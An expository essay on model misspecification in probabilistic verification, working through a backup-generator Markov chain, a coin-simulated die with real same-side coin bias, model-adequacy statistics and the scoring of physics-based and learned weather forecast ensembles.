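# Model misspecification in probabilistic verification: when a false model still predicts well, and when a proof built on it fails

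## What probabilistic verification proves, and why its models are approximate

Probabilistic verification is a branch of computer science for proving statements about uncertain systems, such as "the chance that this airbag fails to open in time is at most one in a thousand". Engineers have applied it to pacemakers, satellites, communication protocols and robots. The proof is about a model of the system, which is a mathematical description that gives probabilities for what happens next. Every such model simplifies the real system. Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its adjustable numbers would reproduce the real process, and the word also covers a model whose form is right but whose numbers are off. Misspecification matters because the proved statement, or guarantee, holds for the real system only if the model describes the relevant behaviour correctly.

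### Computing the probability of a bad state

The simplest model in the field is the Markov chain. It consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. Its defining assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones.

Take an invented example, a backup generator that has to start when the mains fail. It has three states: starting, running and broken. Each attempt to start succeeds with probability 0.9, misfires with probability 0.099 (the generator then tries again), and wrecks the engine with probability 0.001. Running and broken are final. Write x(state) for the probability of ever reaching "broken" from that state. Then:

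x(broken) = 1

x(running) = 0

x(starting) = 0.9 · x(running) + 0.099 · x(starting) + 0.001 · x(broken)

The third equation averages over the three things that can happen next. Substituting the first two values gives x(starting) = 0.099 · x(starting) + 0.001, so x(starting) is 0.001/0.901, or about 0.00111.

A realistic model has one such equation for every state, and a probabilistic model checker, such as the widely used programs PRISM and Storm, sets up the equations and solves them. A common method, value iteration, starts with zero for each unknown and repeatedly substitutes the latest estimates into the right-hand sides. For the generator, the estimates are 0.001, 0.001099 and 0.001109, and they settle within a few more rounds. The systems of equations can get large. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, model a children's board game about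 picking fruit with around 22,500 states. Dave Parker (2025), in *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, describes a PRISM analysis of how two Bluetooth devices find each other. The analysis covered more than 17 billion starting configurations and exposed flaws in a simpler analysis that used a formula.

The user writes the requirement in a formal notation, such as "P≤0.002 [ F broken ]", which means that the probability of ever reaching "broken" is at most 0.002. In one of Parker's examples, an airbag must deploy within two time units of the trigger with probability at least 0.999. The model checker reports whether the model meets the requirement, and it can also report the probability itself.

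Many systems involve choices as well as chance. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with choices added: in each state an agent picks an action, and the action affects the probabilities of the next state. A rule for picking actions is a policy, and fixing a policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. Suppose the generator's controller can also turn the engine over for longer, which starts it with probability 0.95, misfires with probability 0.046 and wrecks it with probability 0.004. The worst case over all policies solves

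x(starting) = max { 0.099 · x(starting) + 0.001, 0.046 · x(starting) + 0.004 }

which comes to about 0.0042 and violates the requirement. With "min" in place of "max" the answer is 0.0011 again, and the requirement holds. (Equations of this type carry the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman.) A verifier who has no control over the choices must check the worst policy. A designer who does control them needs only one good policy, and Storm can output it.

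### From the model to the machine

A successful check proves a statement of the form "model M meets requirement R". For the generator, it proves that a chain with these three states and these numbers has at most a 0.002 probability of reaching "broken". This is a mathematical result about the chain, and it would hold even if no generator existed. To conclude anything about the real generator, an engineer needs a second premise, that the generator's breakdown behavior is close enough to the chain's. Calculations inside the model can't support that premise, so the engineer has to rely on observations, which can mislead.

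Parker cautions in his slides that probabilistic model checking must assume accurate models. Paulson (2025) argues more generally, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, that theorems about the real world are theorems about models of it, and that "things could go rogue tomorrow" however accurate a model has been so far.

Some of the error in a model is deliberate. Each extra variable multiplies the number of states, and Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this growth often makes the full model impossible to build, so modellers leave detail out. Other error comes from finite data. They also note that the exact transition probabilities an MDP requires are often unavailable, so people estimate them. Suppose the generator's figure of 0.001 came from 2,000 test starts in which two engines broke. A 95 per cent confidence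 interval then runs from roughly 0.0001 to 0.0036, and at the upper end the model checker's answer changes from yes to no.

A model can also omit causes that nobody thought of. On 5 October 1960, the American missile early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals back to earth. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, uses this incident to show that a proof about the station's program would probably not have helped, because the designers' model did not include the moon. Finally, a model can go out of date. Engines wear and people change how they use a system, so last year's tests may no longer describe it accurately.

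These errors are of two kinds, which need different repairs. A parameter error is a wrong number in a model whose form is right. More data will shrink it, and until then a verifier can give each probability a range and check the worst case, which is the idea behind interval models. A structural error is a wrong form, such as a missing state, a missing cause or a false assumption of independence.

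The generator can also illustrate a structural error. Suppose that misfires usually come from a weak battery. The first attempt goes as before, but after a misfire each new attempt starts the engine with probability only 0.5, misfires again with probability 0.45 and wrecks it with probability 0.05. After a first misfire, the chance of an eventual wreck is therefore 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven. The overall chance is 0.001 + 0.099 × 1/11 = 0.01, nine times what the three-state chain gave, although every number in the chain was correct for a first attempt. A million more test starts on freshly charged batteries would not have revealed the problem. Changing the numbers cannot fully repair the chain either, because it has a single "starting" state and the real process needs two, with wreck probabilities of 0.001 and 0.05 per attempt.

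### "All models are wrong"

The usual reason given for relying on models, even though they all have faults of this kind, comes from the British statistician George Box. In *Science and Statistics* (1976), Box argued that since all models are wrong, a scientist cannot reach a correct one by adding detail. He advised scientists to look for a simple description and watch for important errors rather than worry about minor ones.

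A second paper, in 1979, gave the best-known example, the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which links the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys it exactly, because molecules take up room and attract one another, and the law leaves out both effects. It is still a good approximation for many gases under ordinary conditions, and its form is informative because it follows from a physical picture of molecules in motion. Box thought there was no need to ask whether such a model is true, only whether it is illuminating and useful. Robert Boyle found the relation between pressure and volume in 1663 in experiments at room temperature, as the Office of Nuclear Energy's *Empirical Math Model* (2013) recounts, but the law is a poor approximation near the point where a gas turns to liquid. In a 1987 textbook excerpted by Today in Science History, Box and Norman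 Draper accordingly treat usefulness as a matter of degree and ask how wrong a model can be before it is no longer useful.

Some statisticians find Box's slogan unhelpful. David Cox objected in 1995 that the word "model" already implies simplification and idealisation, so calling all models wrong adds nothing. J. Michael Steele compared models to city maps, which are wrong if they misname a building but not if they fail to reproduce the whole city. On this view, the slogan is trivial if "wrong" means "incomplete", and mistaken if it means that the modeller has asserted something false.

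The objection is fair, but if models were never meant to be exactly true, we need another standard for separating good ones from bad ones, and "useful" is too vague. Anyone who depends on a guarantee will want to know what the model is useful for and how to tell whether it is.

### Adequacy for purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that it makes little sense to test whether a model is true when everyone already knows it is not. She also warns that people who believe they have "confirmed the model" by matching it to some observations tend to trust its other results too, including those its simplifications have distorted. She proposes testing the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

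Parker distinguishes two senses in which a model can be adequate for a purpose. In a single instance, a model is adequate if using it achieves the purpose, which can happen by luck. For a type of use, a model is adequate if using it in cases of that type is very likely to achieve the purpose. A guarantee requires this second, stronger sense. The type of use covers who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances, as well as what is being modelled. For instance, a forecasting model may fail because one of its simplifications amplifies the usual errors in its starting data, yet work well with a better method of measuring the starting conditions.

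The generator with the weak battery shows that a false model can still be adequate for some purposes. Suppose an engineer has records of 1,000 real power cuts, and the frequencies in them match the true probabilities. The records contain 1,180 attempts: 990 starts, 180 misfires and 10 wrecks. The engineer doesn't know about the battery, so she pools all the attempts and fits the three-state chain. The chain is structurally false, but it gives the correct probability that the generator ends up broken, 10/(990 + 10), or one in a hundred. Now suppose the first attempt has misfired and an operator wants to know whether it is safe to try again. Because the chain is memoryless, it still gives a probability of one in a hundred, when the true figure is one in eleven. The same chain is therefore perfect for planning how many spare engines to buy, but dangerous for deciding whether to try again after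 a misfire.

*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave less weight to some of the latest generation of models, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

The direct way to establish a model's adequacy is to try it on a sample of its intended uses and score its predictions. Parker points out that this is often undesirable or impossible, as when testing a simulation of drifting radioactive material would mean waiting for a reactor breach. The problem is acute for the statements that verifiers most like to prove. To show by trial alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure has a probability of at most one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The alternative is indirect testing, in which evaluators look at how the model does in other situations and then argue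 that the difference does not matter. Good results over flat ground, for example, give only weak support for using the simulation at a reactor among hills.

It can also be unclear whose purpose counts. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that the standard can fail as a tool of evaluation when one group produces the data and another uses them. Something similar could happen with the generator. A manufacturer who publishes the one-in-a-hundred chain for planning spares cannot know that a hospital will consult it during a power cut. I think the definition survives this, but somebody has to check adequacy again whenever a model passes to a new user.

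### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists had already disagreed about the gap between model and machine for ordinary program proofs, which involve no probabilities. Such a proof shows that a program meets a specification, a formal description of what the program should do. In a 1985 essay, Smith asked how much we can learn from such a proof about a computer acting in the world. If the specification requires two numbers whose product is C, a program can provably meet it by always answering 1 and C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, even if the programmer wanted 2 and 7. The proof establishes that two formal texts, the program and its specification, agree, and Smith wanted the profession to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Both texts also rest on the same model of the world. Logicians had a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but Smith argued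 that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. Simulations could not fill this gap because they rely on the model too.

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made the stronger claim that a completely reliable general method of guaranteeing what programs do was "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program in a computer causes physical effects, which people learn about from experience, without certainty. He was arguing against the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that one can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by pure deduction.

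In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, saying the field did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare had promised them, and that his article drew a narrower conclusion than his critics claimed, namely that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

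Other critics addressed the gap between a physical device and its mathematical counterpart. Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports a letter by Bevier, Young and another Smith, who held that this gap is too small to matter at the level of logic gates. They added that denying any relation between the two would make physical science impossible. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, argues in five lines that if a specification is logically always true, there is a one-step proof that any real, running program meets it. This refutes a claim that such proofs are strictly impossible, but a specification that every machine meets has no practical use.

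Barwise thought people on both sides kept confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, a mistake he named the Fallacy of Identification. Even Hoare's sentence can be read in two ways. The original referred to executing a program "in any given environment", words missing from Barwise's quotation until a reader, Richard Dudley, complained. Barwise replied that "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. If it means the physical surroundings, Fetzer is right and proof is impossible. If it means the description, proof is possible, but its value depends on how well the description fits the surroundings. Barwise thought the fit was usually good for the computer itself but much worse for users and their surroundings, which is where he expected proofs to mislead.

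Later practice supports this. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test it. According to Paulson, they test timing, code that the proof assumes is correct, and whether the verified interface is the one people intended. He adds that the evidence suggests bugs do not turn up in the verified code. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, has since come close to Smith's 1985 position. In a column quoted by the computing blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

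Probabilistic verification relies on less certain assumptions than program proof does. A logic gate almost always follows its mathematical description. The generator's probability of 0.001, however, is an estimate of how metal, fuel and batteries behave, and the independence of its attempts is a guess.

### Making the machine fit the model

Edward Lee, an engineer at Berkeley, points out that when a model and a machine don't match, one can also change the machine. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee (2015) distinguishes the thing being modelled from the model and from the modelling paradigm, such as Newtonian mechanics. On egdaylight's account of Lee's view, a scientist makes a model to fit the world as it is, whereas an engineer can start from the model, as a builder does with a blueprint, and make a thing that matches it. Both still have to assume that the thing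 stays within the conditions where the model applies.

This approach has been very successful in digital electronics. Voltages in a chip vary continuously, but designers space the clock ticks so that each voltage has time to settle at a high or low level before the next step uses it. The circuit's behavior then matches its description in zeros and ones for billions of steps.

The generator's owner could do the same on a small scale. If the controller switches to a fully charged spare battery after every misfire, each attempt is again like a first attempt. The three-state chain becomes a fair description of the generator and the figure of 0.0011 applies again, so the engineer has removed a structural error without changing the model. Designers have much less control over conditions outside the machine. They cannot stop a cold night from bringing down the power lines and thickening the engine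 oil at the same time, so they will have to correct a model that treats those two events as independent.

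## A tossed coin and a simulated die: a small error that can be measured

Simulating a die with a coin is a standard first example in probabilistic model checking. It is the recommended starting point for newcomers in PRISM's tutorial, and Křetínský (2023), in *Recent Advances in Model Checking*, opens a practical course with it. Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao published the procedure in 1976. Its proof is a few lines long and assumes that coin flips are fair and independent. People have since flipped enough coins to measure how far real flips depart from that assumption.

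### Six faces from a fair coin

The first flip picks one of two halves. Heads leads to the left half, which produces a 1, 2 or 3, and tails leads to the right half, which produces a 4, 5 or 6. In the left half the user flips twice more:

- heads, heads: go back to the top of the left half and flip twice again
- heads, tails: the roll is 1
- tails, heads: the roll is 2
- tails, tails: the roll is 3

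The right half is a mirror image with heads and tails exchanged. Tails-tails goes back to the top of that half, tails-heads gives 6, heads-tails gives 5 and heads-heads gives 4.

Let a be the probability of eventually rolling a 1 from the top of the left half. Two fair flips come up heads-tails with probability 1/4. With probability 1/4 they come up heads-heads and the user is back where she started. So

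a = 1/4 + (1/4) · a

which gives a = 1/3. The same equation holds for 2 and for 3. The first flip leads to the left half with probability 1/2, so each of these faces has probability 1/6, and by symmetry so do 4, 5 and 6. The average number of flips follows in the same way. From the top of either half it is E = 2 + E/4, or 8/3, and the first flip brings the total to 11/3. Knuth and Yao showed that no procedure can do better.

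In *Dice Programs*, PRISM's developers get both results by solving the equations iteratively, and the answer for each face agrees with 1/6 to six decimal places. They were repeating work by Joe Hurd, who had verified the procedure with a theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions. Both verifications assume that the user has a supply of independent flips, each equally likely to come up 1 or 0, a premise that *Optimal rolling of fair dice using fair coins* (2024) states explicitly. Every multiplication of 1/2 by 1/2 in the derivation above relies on this assumption.

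Verifiers have also studied this die with unfair coins. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, use two coins at different steps of the procedure and leave their probabilities of heads, x and y, unspecified. The probability of rolling a 2 becomes the formula

x(1 − x)(1 − y) / (1 − xy)

which is 1/6 when both coins are fair. If x is 0.4 and y is 0.7 it drops to 0.1, and the die then fails a requirement from *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) that a 2 should come up with probability above 0.15. Jansen and his co-authors count a coin as "almost fair" if its probability of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Even almost fair coins can break the requirement, since x = 0.45 and y = 0.55 give 0.148. Analysing a whole range of values like this protects a verifier against parameter errors. But every flip in these models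 is still independent of the one before, and real coins turn out to have the opposite fault: their probability of heads is right and their independence is not.

### What 350,757 flips showed

In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery published a physical model in which a flipped coin slightly favours the side it started on because it wobbles. As Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains, an arrow standing at right angles on the face that starts upward would travel round a circle during the flight, and a wobbly flip usually shifts that circle towards the starting side. The coin therefore spends a little more time with that side up. The three researchers estimated from 27 flips filmed at high speed that a coin would land as it started about 51 per cent of the time.

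The mathematician John Kerrich got 5,067 heads in 10,000 coin flips, and the statistician Karl Pearson got 12,012 tails in 24,000. Neither recorded which side was up at the start, so their results could not show whether coins tend to land on the side they started on. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) recorded the starting side in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people flipped 44 kinds of coin in sequences of about 100. They chose the starting side of the first flip at random, caught the coin in the hand, and started each later flip with whichever side had just landed facing up.

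The coins landed on the side they had started from 178,079 times out of 350,757, a rate of 0.508 (95 per cent interval 0.506 to 0.509). They came up heads at a rate of 0.500. The same-side rate ranged from 0.487 to 0.601 across people, whereas the rate of heads hardly varied between coins.

Nearly all the flippers were co-authors and knew the hypothesis, so some of them could have influenced the result. Bartoš and his co-authors think this unlikely, and they videotaped the flipping and audited the recordings. When they left out the four people with the highest rates, the overall rate was still 0.506. In another researcher's informal replication, 820 people flipped a coin ten times each, and the rate was 0.509. The bias seems to fade with practice. The estimated rate at the start was about 0.515, and judging from the data, around 10,000 flips might be enough to remove nearly all of the bias,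 though tiredness or inattention could also explain the decline.

### Rolling the die with a real coin

Suppose the user of the die flips as the volunteers did, with a random starting side for the first flip and each later flip starting from the side that last landed. Let q be the probability of landing on the starting side. The first flip is still heads with probability 1/2. A user at the top of the left half has always just flipped heads, so the four outcomes of the next two flips have these probabilities:

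- heads, heads (go back): q²
- heads, tails (roll 1): q(1 − q)
- tails, heads (roll 2): (1 − q)²
- tails, tails (roll 3): (1 − q)q

The equation for a 1 is now a = q(1 − q) + q² · a. Since 1 − q² = (1 − q)(1 + q), it gives a = q/(1 + q). The same steps give q/(1 + q) for a 3 and (1 − q)/(1 + q) for a 2. Halving these for the first flip, and using the mirror image for the right half, gives

P(1) = P(3) = P(4) = P(6) = q / (2(1 + q))

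P(2) = P(5) = (1 − q) / (2(1 + q))

A 2 or a 5 requires the coin to change sides twice in a row, so a coin that tends to stay on the same side produces fewer of them.

| | Fair coin (q = 0.5) | Average flipper (q = 0.508) | Most biased flipper (q = 0.601) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 1, 3, 4, 6 | 0.1667 | 0.1684 | 0.1877 |
| Each of 2, 5 | 0.1667 | 0.1631 | 0.1246 |
| Average number of flips | 3.67 | 3.70 | 4.13 |

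The independent model of the coin has a structural error. Its probability of heads, 1/2, is already correct, and no other value would make independent flips behave like these. The error is easier to fix in the die's Markov chain, because each state happens to record the last flip. The verifier can keep all the states and only has to replace some of the transition probabilities of 1/2 with q or 1 − q, whereas the model of the generator with the weak battery needed an extra state.

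The dependence returns over repeated rolls if the user starts each roll from the side on which the previous one ended. With this layout, rolls of 1, 3 and 5 end on tails and rolls of 2, 4 and 6 end on heads, so an odd roll is followed by a 4, 5 or 6 with probability q, and an even roll by a 1, 2 or 3 with probability q. A proof about one roll does not cover this dependence. Anybody who needs exact results can remove it by randomising the starting side before every flip, for instance by shaking the coin in cupped hands. The flips are then independent and fair whatever q is, and the original proof applies again. This is Lee's strategy, described in the previous section, of changing the machine to suit the model.

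### Requirements with a tolerance

The proved statement, that each face has probability exactly 1/6, is false for a die simulated with the average flipper's coin tosses. The error for a 2 is 0.0035, more than three thousand times PRISM's reported numerical precision, so running the model checker for longer would not reduce it. A requirement with a tolerance is more robust. For example, the requirement that each face has probability within 0.01 of 1/6 holds for the average flipper, but fails for the most biased one, whose probabilities for 2 and 5 are off by 0.042.

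Solving the formulas for q shows that the requirement holds as long as q is between about 0.478 and 0.523. Five of the 48 people had observed rates above that range, and nobody was below it. For two of the five, the 95 per cent interval extends below 0.523, so only three clearly fail, and practice might bring even them within the limit.

The false guarantee has now become a conditional one. If q is constant and lies in this range, each face's probability is within 0.01 of 1/6. People can check this condition by measuring q. The guarantee can fail if q is not constant. A flipper who could vary q between 0.478 and 0.522 from one flip to the next could favour staying put at the top of the left half and changing sides one flip later, which would raise the probability of a 1 to about 0.18, more than 0.01 above 1/6.

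A tolerance also has to fit the event of interest. For a player who wins on 1, 3, 4 or 6, the errors on all four faces add up. With the average flipper, her chance of winning is 0.6737 instead of 0.6667. This difference of 0.007 is the total variation distance between the simulated die and a fair one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the most biased flipper it is 0.084. If every set of faces must be within 0.01 of its fair probability, 16 of the 48 people fail on their observed rates, compared with five when the requirement applied only to single faces.

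The acceptable tolerance depends on the use. In Scientific American's *Scientists Destroy Illusion That Coin Toss Flips Are 50–50*, the statistician Amelia McNamara points out that a bias of one per cent is not perceptible in a few flips, so coin tosses are as good as random for day-to-day decisions. A casino would have to be stricter. A tolerance of 0.01 is useless for a failure that is supposed to happen once in a million runs, and dependence can also distort the prediction of such a failure far more than it distorts predictions about a die.

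### Data that look like the model's

To set a tolerance, you need to know which probability matters and roughly how the model is wrong. But often people have only a model and some data. For such cases, the statistician Laurie Davies proposed a way to judge a model without assuming that it, or any other model, is true. In *On p-values*, Davies (2016) calls a model an adequate approximation to a data set if typical data generated from the model look like the real data.

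To make "look like" precise, a statistician chooses some features of the data, works out the range in which each would usually fall if the model had generated the data, and checks whether the features of the real data all fall within their ranges. For a bell-shaped normal distribution, Davies uses the mean, the variance, the most extreme value and the overall shape. Davies lists the normal distributions that pass every check for a set of measurements of copper in drinking water. If the smallest measurement is lowered from 1.7 to 1.267 milligrams per litre, only one distribution is left in the calculation. Davies takes this to mean that almost no normal distribution is adequate for the data, whereas someone who assumed that the data must be normal would conclude that the copper level was known very precisely.

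Whether data seem to contradict a model depends largely on which features a researcher checks. Hennig (2020), in *Frequentism-as-model*, imagines a sequence of 50 zeros, then 50 ones, then 50 zeros, and so on. Independent fair flips would produce exactly this sequence with the same probability as any other of its length, so its probability is no reason to reject the model. The sequence also has the right proportion of ones. Its runs are much longer than the model would lead us to expect, but a researcher has to decide that run lengths matter. Hennig cares about them because long runs suggest dependence, which can make a later calculation, such as a confidence interval for the proportion of ones, misleading.

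The coin data are a less extreme example of the same thing. In 350,757 independent fair flips, the expected number of heads is 175,378.5, with a standard deviation of about 296. The volunteers got 175,421, which is typical. The model predicts the same average and spread for same-side landings, but the volunteers got about 2,700 more than expected, an excess of about nine standard deviations. So the fair-coin model fits the number of heads well but the number of same-side landings very badly.

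### How many flips it takes to reject a fair coin

With 350,757 flips, a statistician can reject even a very good model. Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, start from Box's premise that all models are wrong and measure a model's quality by how much data it takes to reject it. Their credibility index is the sample size at which a test with a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a true model would reject the model being assessed half the time. A large index means that the model is hard to tell from the real process, and a true model has an infinite index.

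Their main example is the blood pressure of 1,239 women, which looks close to a normal distribution except in the tails. The common Kolmogorov–Smirnov test decisively rejects normality on the full data. Lindsay and Liu then drew many smaller samples from these data and tested each one. The test rejected normality for only 13 per cent of samples of 100 readings and for about half of samples of 315, so the index is 315. The index is 220 with the Shapiro–Wilk test and 240 with a chi-square test. The tests respond to different departures from normality, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more sensitive to the centre of the data than to the tails. Lindsay and Liu conclude that the test has to suit the purpose. Some tests also reject normality because of trivial details. In a separate set of 2,603 women's heights, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected normality only after they rounded the heights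 to whole centimetres.

The index for the fair coin takes only a few lines to work out. In n independent fair flips, the number of same-side landings averages n/2 with a standard deviation of √n/2, and a 5 per cent test rejects the model when the count is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average. The real coin produces an average excess of n(q − 0.5). The test will reject about half the time when this excess just reaches the threshold:

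n(q − 0.5) = 1.96 · √n/2

n = 0.96 / (q − 0.5)²

The unrounded rate in the experiment was 0.5077, which gives about 16,200 flips. For the most biased flipper, the number is about 95, fewer than in one sequence of the experiment.

The figure helps explain an earlier result. At Berkeley, Janet Larwood flipped a coin 20,000 times starting from heads and found a same-side bias, with 10,231 landings on heads. Priscilla Ku flipped 20,000 times starting from tails and found almost no bias, with 10,014 landings on tails. For an average flipper, 20,000 flips would reveal the bias only about 59 per cent of the time, so it is unsurprising that only one of them found it, even if both had the same average bias.

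A test that counts only heads never reaches a 50 per cent rejection rate. The average number of heads is exactly n/2 whatever q is. The dependence makes the count a little more variable, because heads tend to follow heads, and this raises the rejection rate from 5 to about 5.4 per cent. The rate stays there however long the experiment runs, so someone who counted only heads over a lifetime of flips would have no reason to doubt the model. Lindsay and Liu write that for every real process there is a sample size at which the model's failure becomes obvious, but this holds only if the test can detect that failure.

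Users of the die might prefer an index for the die itself. The most direct test counts 2s and 5s, which should make up a third of all rolls but make up 0.3265. By the same reasoning, the index is about 18,400 rolls, or some 68,000 flips, so a family playing board games will never notice the error.

Kenney and Gu (2018), in *The Adequate Bootstrap*, object that an index is hard to interpret because its meaning changes with the distribution and the type of data. This objection applies directly to the small probabilities that verifiers deal with. Suppose a model puts the chance of a component failing at 0.00001 per trial when it is really 0.0077. The absolute error is the same as the coin's, but a single failure in the first hundred trials would be enough to reject the model, and there is an even chance of seeing one within 90. The same size of error therefore gives an index of 90 for the component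 and 16,200 for the coin.

Other measures do not depend on sample size. *On approximate validation of models* (del Barrio, Inouzhe and Matrán, 2019) uses the smallest share of the data that would have to come from another source for the model to fit the rest. For same-side landings this share is 2q − 1. The average flipper's results are what one would get if 98.5 per cent of flips were fair and the other 1.5 per cent always landed on the side they started on. For the most biased flipper, a fifth of the flips would always have to land on their starting side.

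Lindsay and Liu note that they are interested in description rather than prediction. Their index measures how long a model can be mistaken for the real process, not how good its forecasts are. The value of a forecast also depends on what the forecaster knows. In a preprint of the coin study, Bartoš and colleagues calculate that a person who bets a dollar on each of 1,000 flips, and always knows the starting side, would gain 19 dollars on average. Single-zero roulette would earn a casino about 27 dollars on comparable bets. For a person who knows nothing about the starting side, the fair-coin model gives exactly the right probability for the next flip, so no better forecast is possible.

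## Weather forecasts: judging a false model by its predictions

In meteorology, "verification" means comparing forecasts with what happened, not proving something about a model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) keeps a large set of these "verification statistics", and Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* summarises a recent year of them.

Every model of the atmosphere is false, but forecasters can measure how useful one is because they issue predictions daily and learn the outcomes within about two weeks. Unlike the credibility index from the coin example, a forecast score measures how close the model's probabilities come to what happens.

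### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. It should rain on about 30 per cent of the days when she gives rain a probability of 0.3. Calibration is easy to achieve, because someone who knows that 34 days in 100 are wet can forecast 0.34 every day and be perfectly calibrated. But those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A forecast can also be calibrated overall but not in a subgroup. For instance, the pooled chain for the generator with the weak battery is calibrated over all power cuts but not after a misfire.

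The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 0.7 probability of rain scores 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one.

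Two invented models forecast rain in a single valley over the same 100 days, of which 34 are wet. One simulates wind, cloud and the surrounding hills, but its probabilities are too extreme. The other is a rule with no physics in it, which gives rain a probability of 0.7 when the barometer is falling and 0.1 when it is rising.

| Model | Probability of rain | Days with this forecast | Wet days among them |
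|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.95 | 40 | 29 |
| Simulation | 0.05 | 60 | 5 |
| Barometer rule | 0.7 | 40 | 28 |
| Barometer rule | 0.1 | 60 | 6 |

The simulation is slightly better at sorting the days. If a probability above one half counts as a forecast of rain, it is right on 84 days and the rule on 82. But the rule has the better Brier score:

simulation: (16 × 0.95² + 84 × 0.05²) / 100 = 0.147

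rule: (28 × 0.3² + 12 × 0.7² + 6 × 0.9² + 54 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.138

The simulation scores worse than the rule because each of its 16 confident mistakes adds a penalty of 0.9. Replacing its 0.95 and 0.05 with the observed frequencies, 0.725 and 0.083, would lower its score to 0.126, which is better than the rule's. The less realistic model therefore has the better score on the forecasts as issued, although the simulation contains more information about the weather.

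A forecaster cannot improve her expected Brier score by exaggerating. Suppose she thinks the probability of rain is p and states q. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She has no control over the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she states the probability she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper. With p = 0.7, its expected value is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, so she would minimize it by claiming that rain is certain.

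For quantities such as temperature, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible threshold x, the forecast gives a probability F(x) that the temperature will be at or below x. The CRPS takes the squared error of each of these probabilities, as the Brier score does, and adds them up over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

Here y is the observed temperature, and the bracket is 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 10 and 14 degrees, and the outcome is 11. The forecast probability is 0.5 at every threshold between 10 and 14, so it is off by 0.5 across those 4 degrees. The squared error is 0.25, which makes the score 0.25 × 4, or 1 degree. For a forecast of a single temperature, the CRPS is the size of the error.

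### Physics-based and learned ensembles

ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates future weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so ECMWF runs an ensemble of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If it rains in London in 15 of 50 runs, the forecast probability of rain is 0.3. The equations are sound physics, but the IFS is also misspecified because the computer solves them on a grid and uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a grid box, such as a single thundercloud.

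A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. Its developers fit these numbers to decades of past weather until the network can produce a good forecast a few hours ahead from the present state of the atmosphere. To forecast further ahead, they feed the output back in as input. Probabilistic versions also add random numbers so that repeated runs differ, which makes the model close to a Markov chain. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes its model as a second-order Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend on the present state and the one six hours earlier.

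Strong learned ensembles appeared in 2024, including Google DeepMind's GenCast and ECMWF's *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), a version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) trained to minimise a form of the CRPS. AIFS-CRPS beat the IFS ensemble for most variables and forecast lengths in the medium range. ECMWF (2025) brought a successor, AIFS ENS, into daily operation on 1 July 2025, with 51 forecasts per run, and kept the IFS running beside it. According to Haiden and Chevallier, errors in the AIFS forecasts are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than in the physics-based ones. For rain and snow, the gain amounts to between half a day and a day of extra warning. The AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better, but it is generally worse at predicting their intensity because it forecasts storms that are too weak.

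The lead has since grown. Alet and colleagues compared WeatherNext Cyclones, a newer Google DeepMind model, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and found that it had a significantly better CRPS on 99.2 per cent of the combinations of variable, height and lead time. Its five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for the physics-based ensemble and 335 for GenCast.

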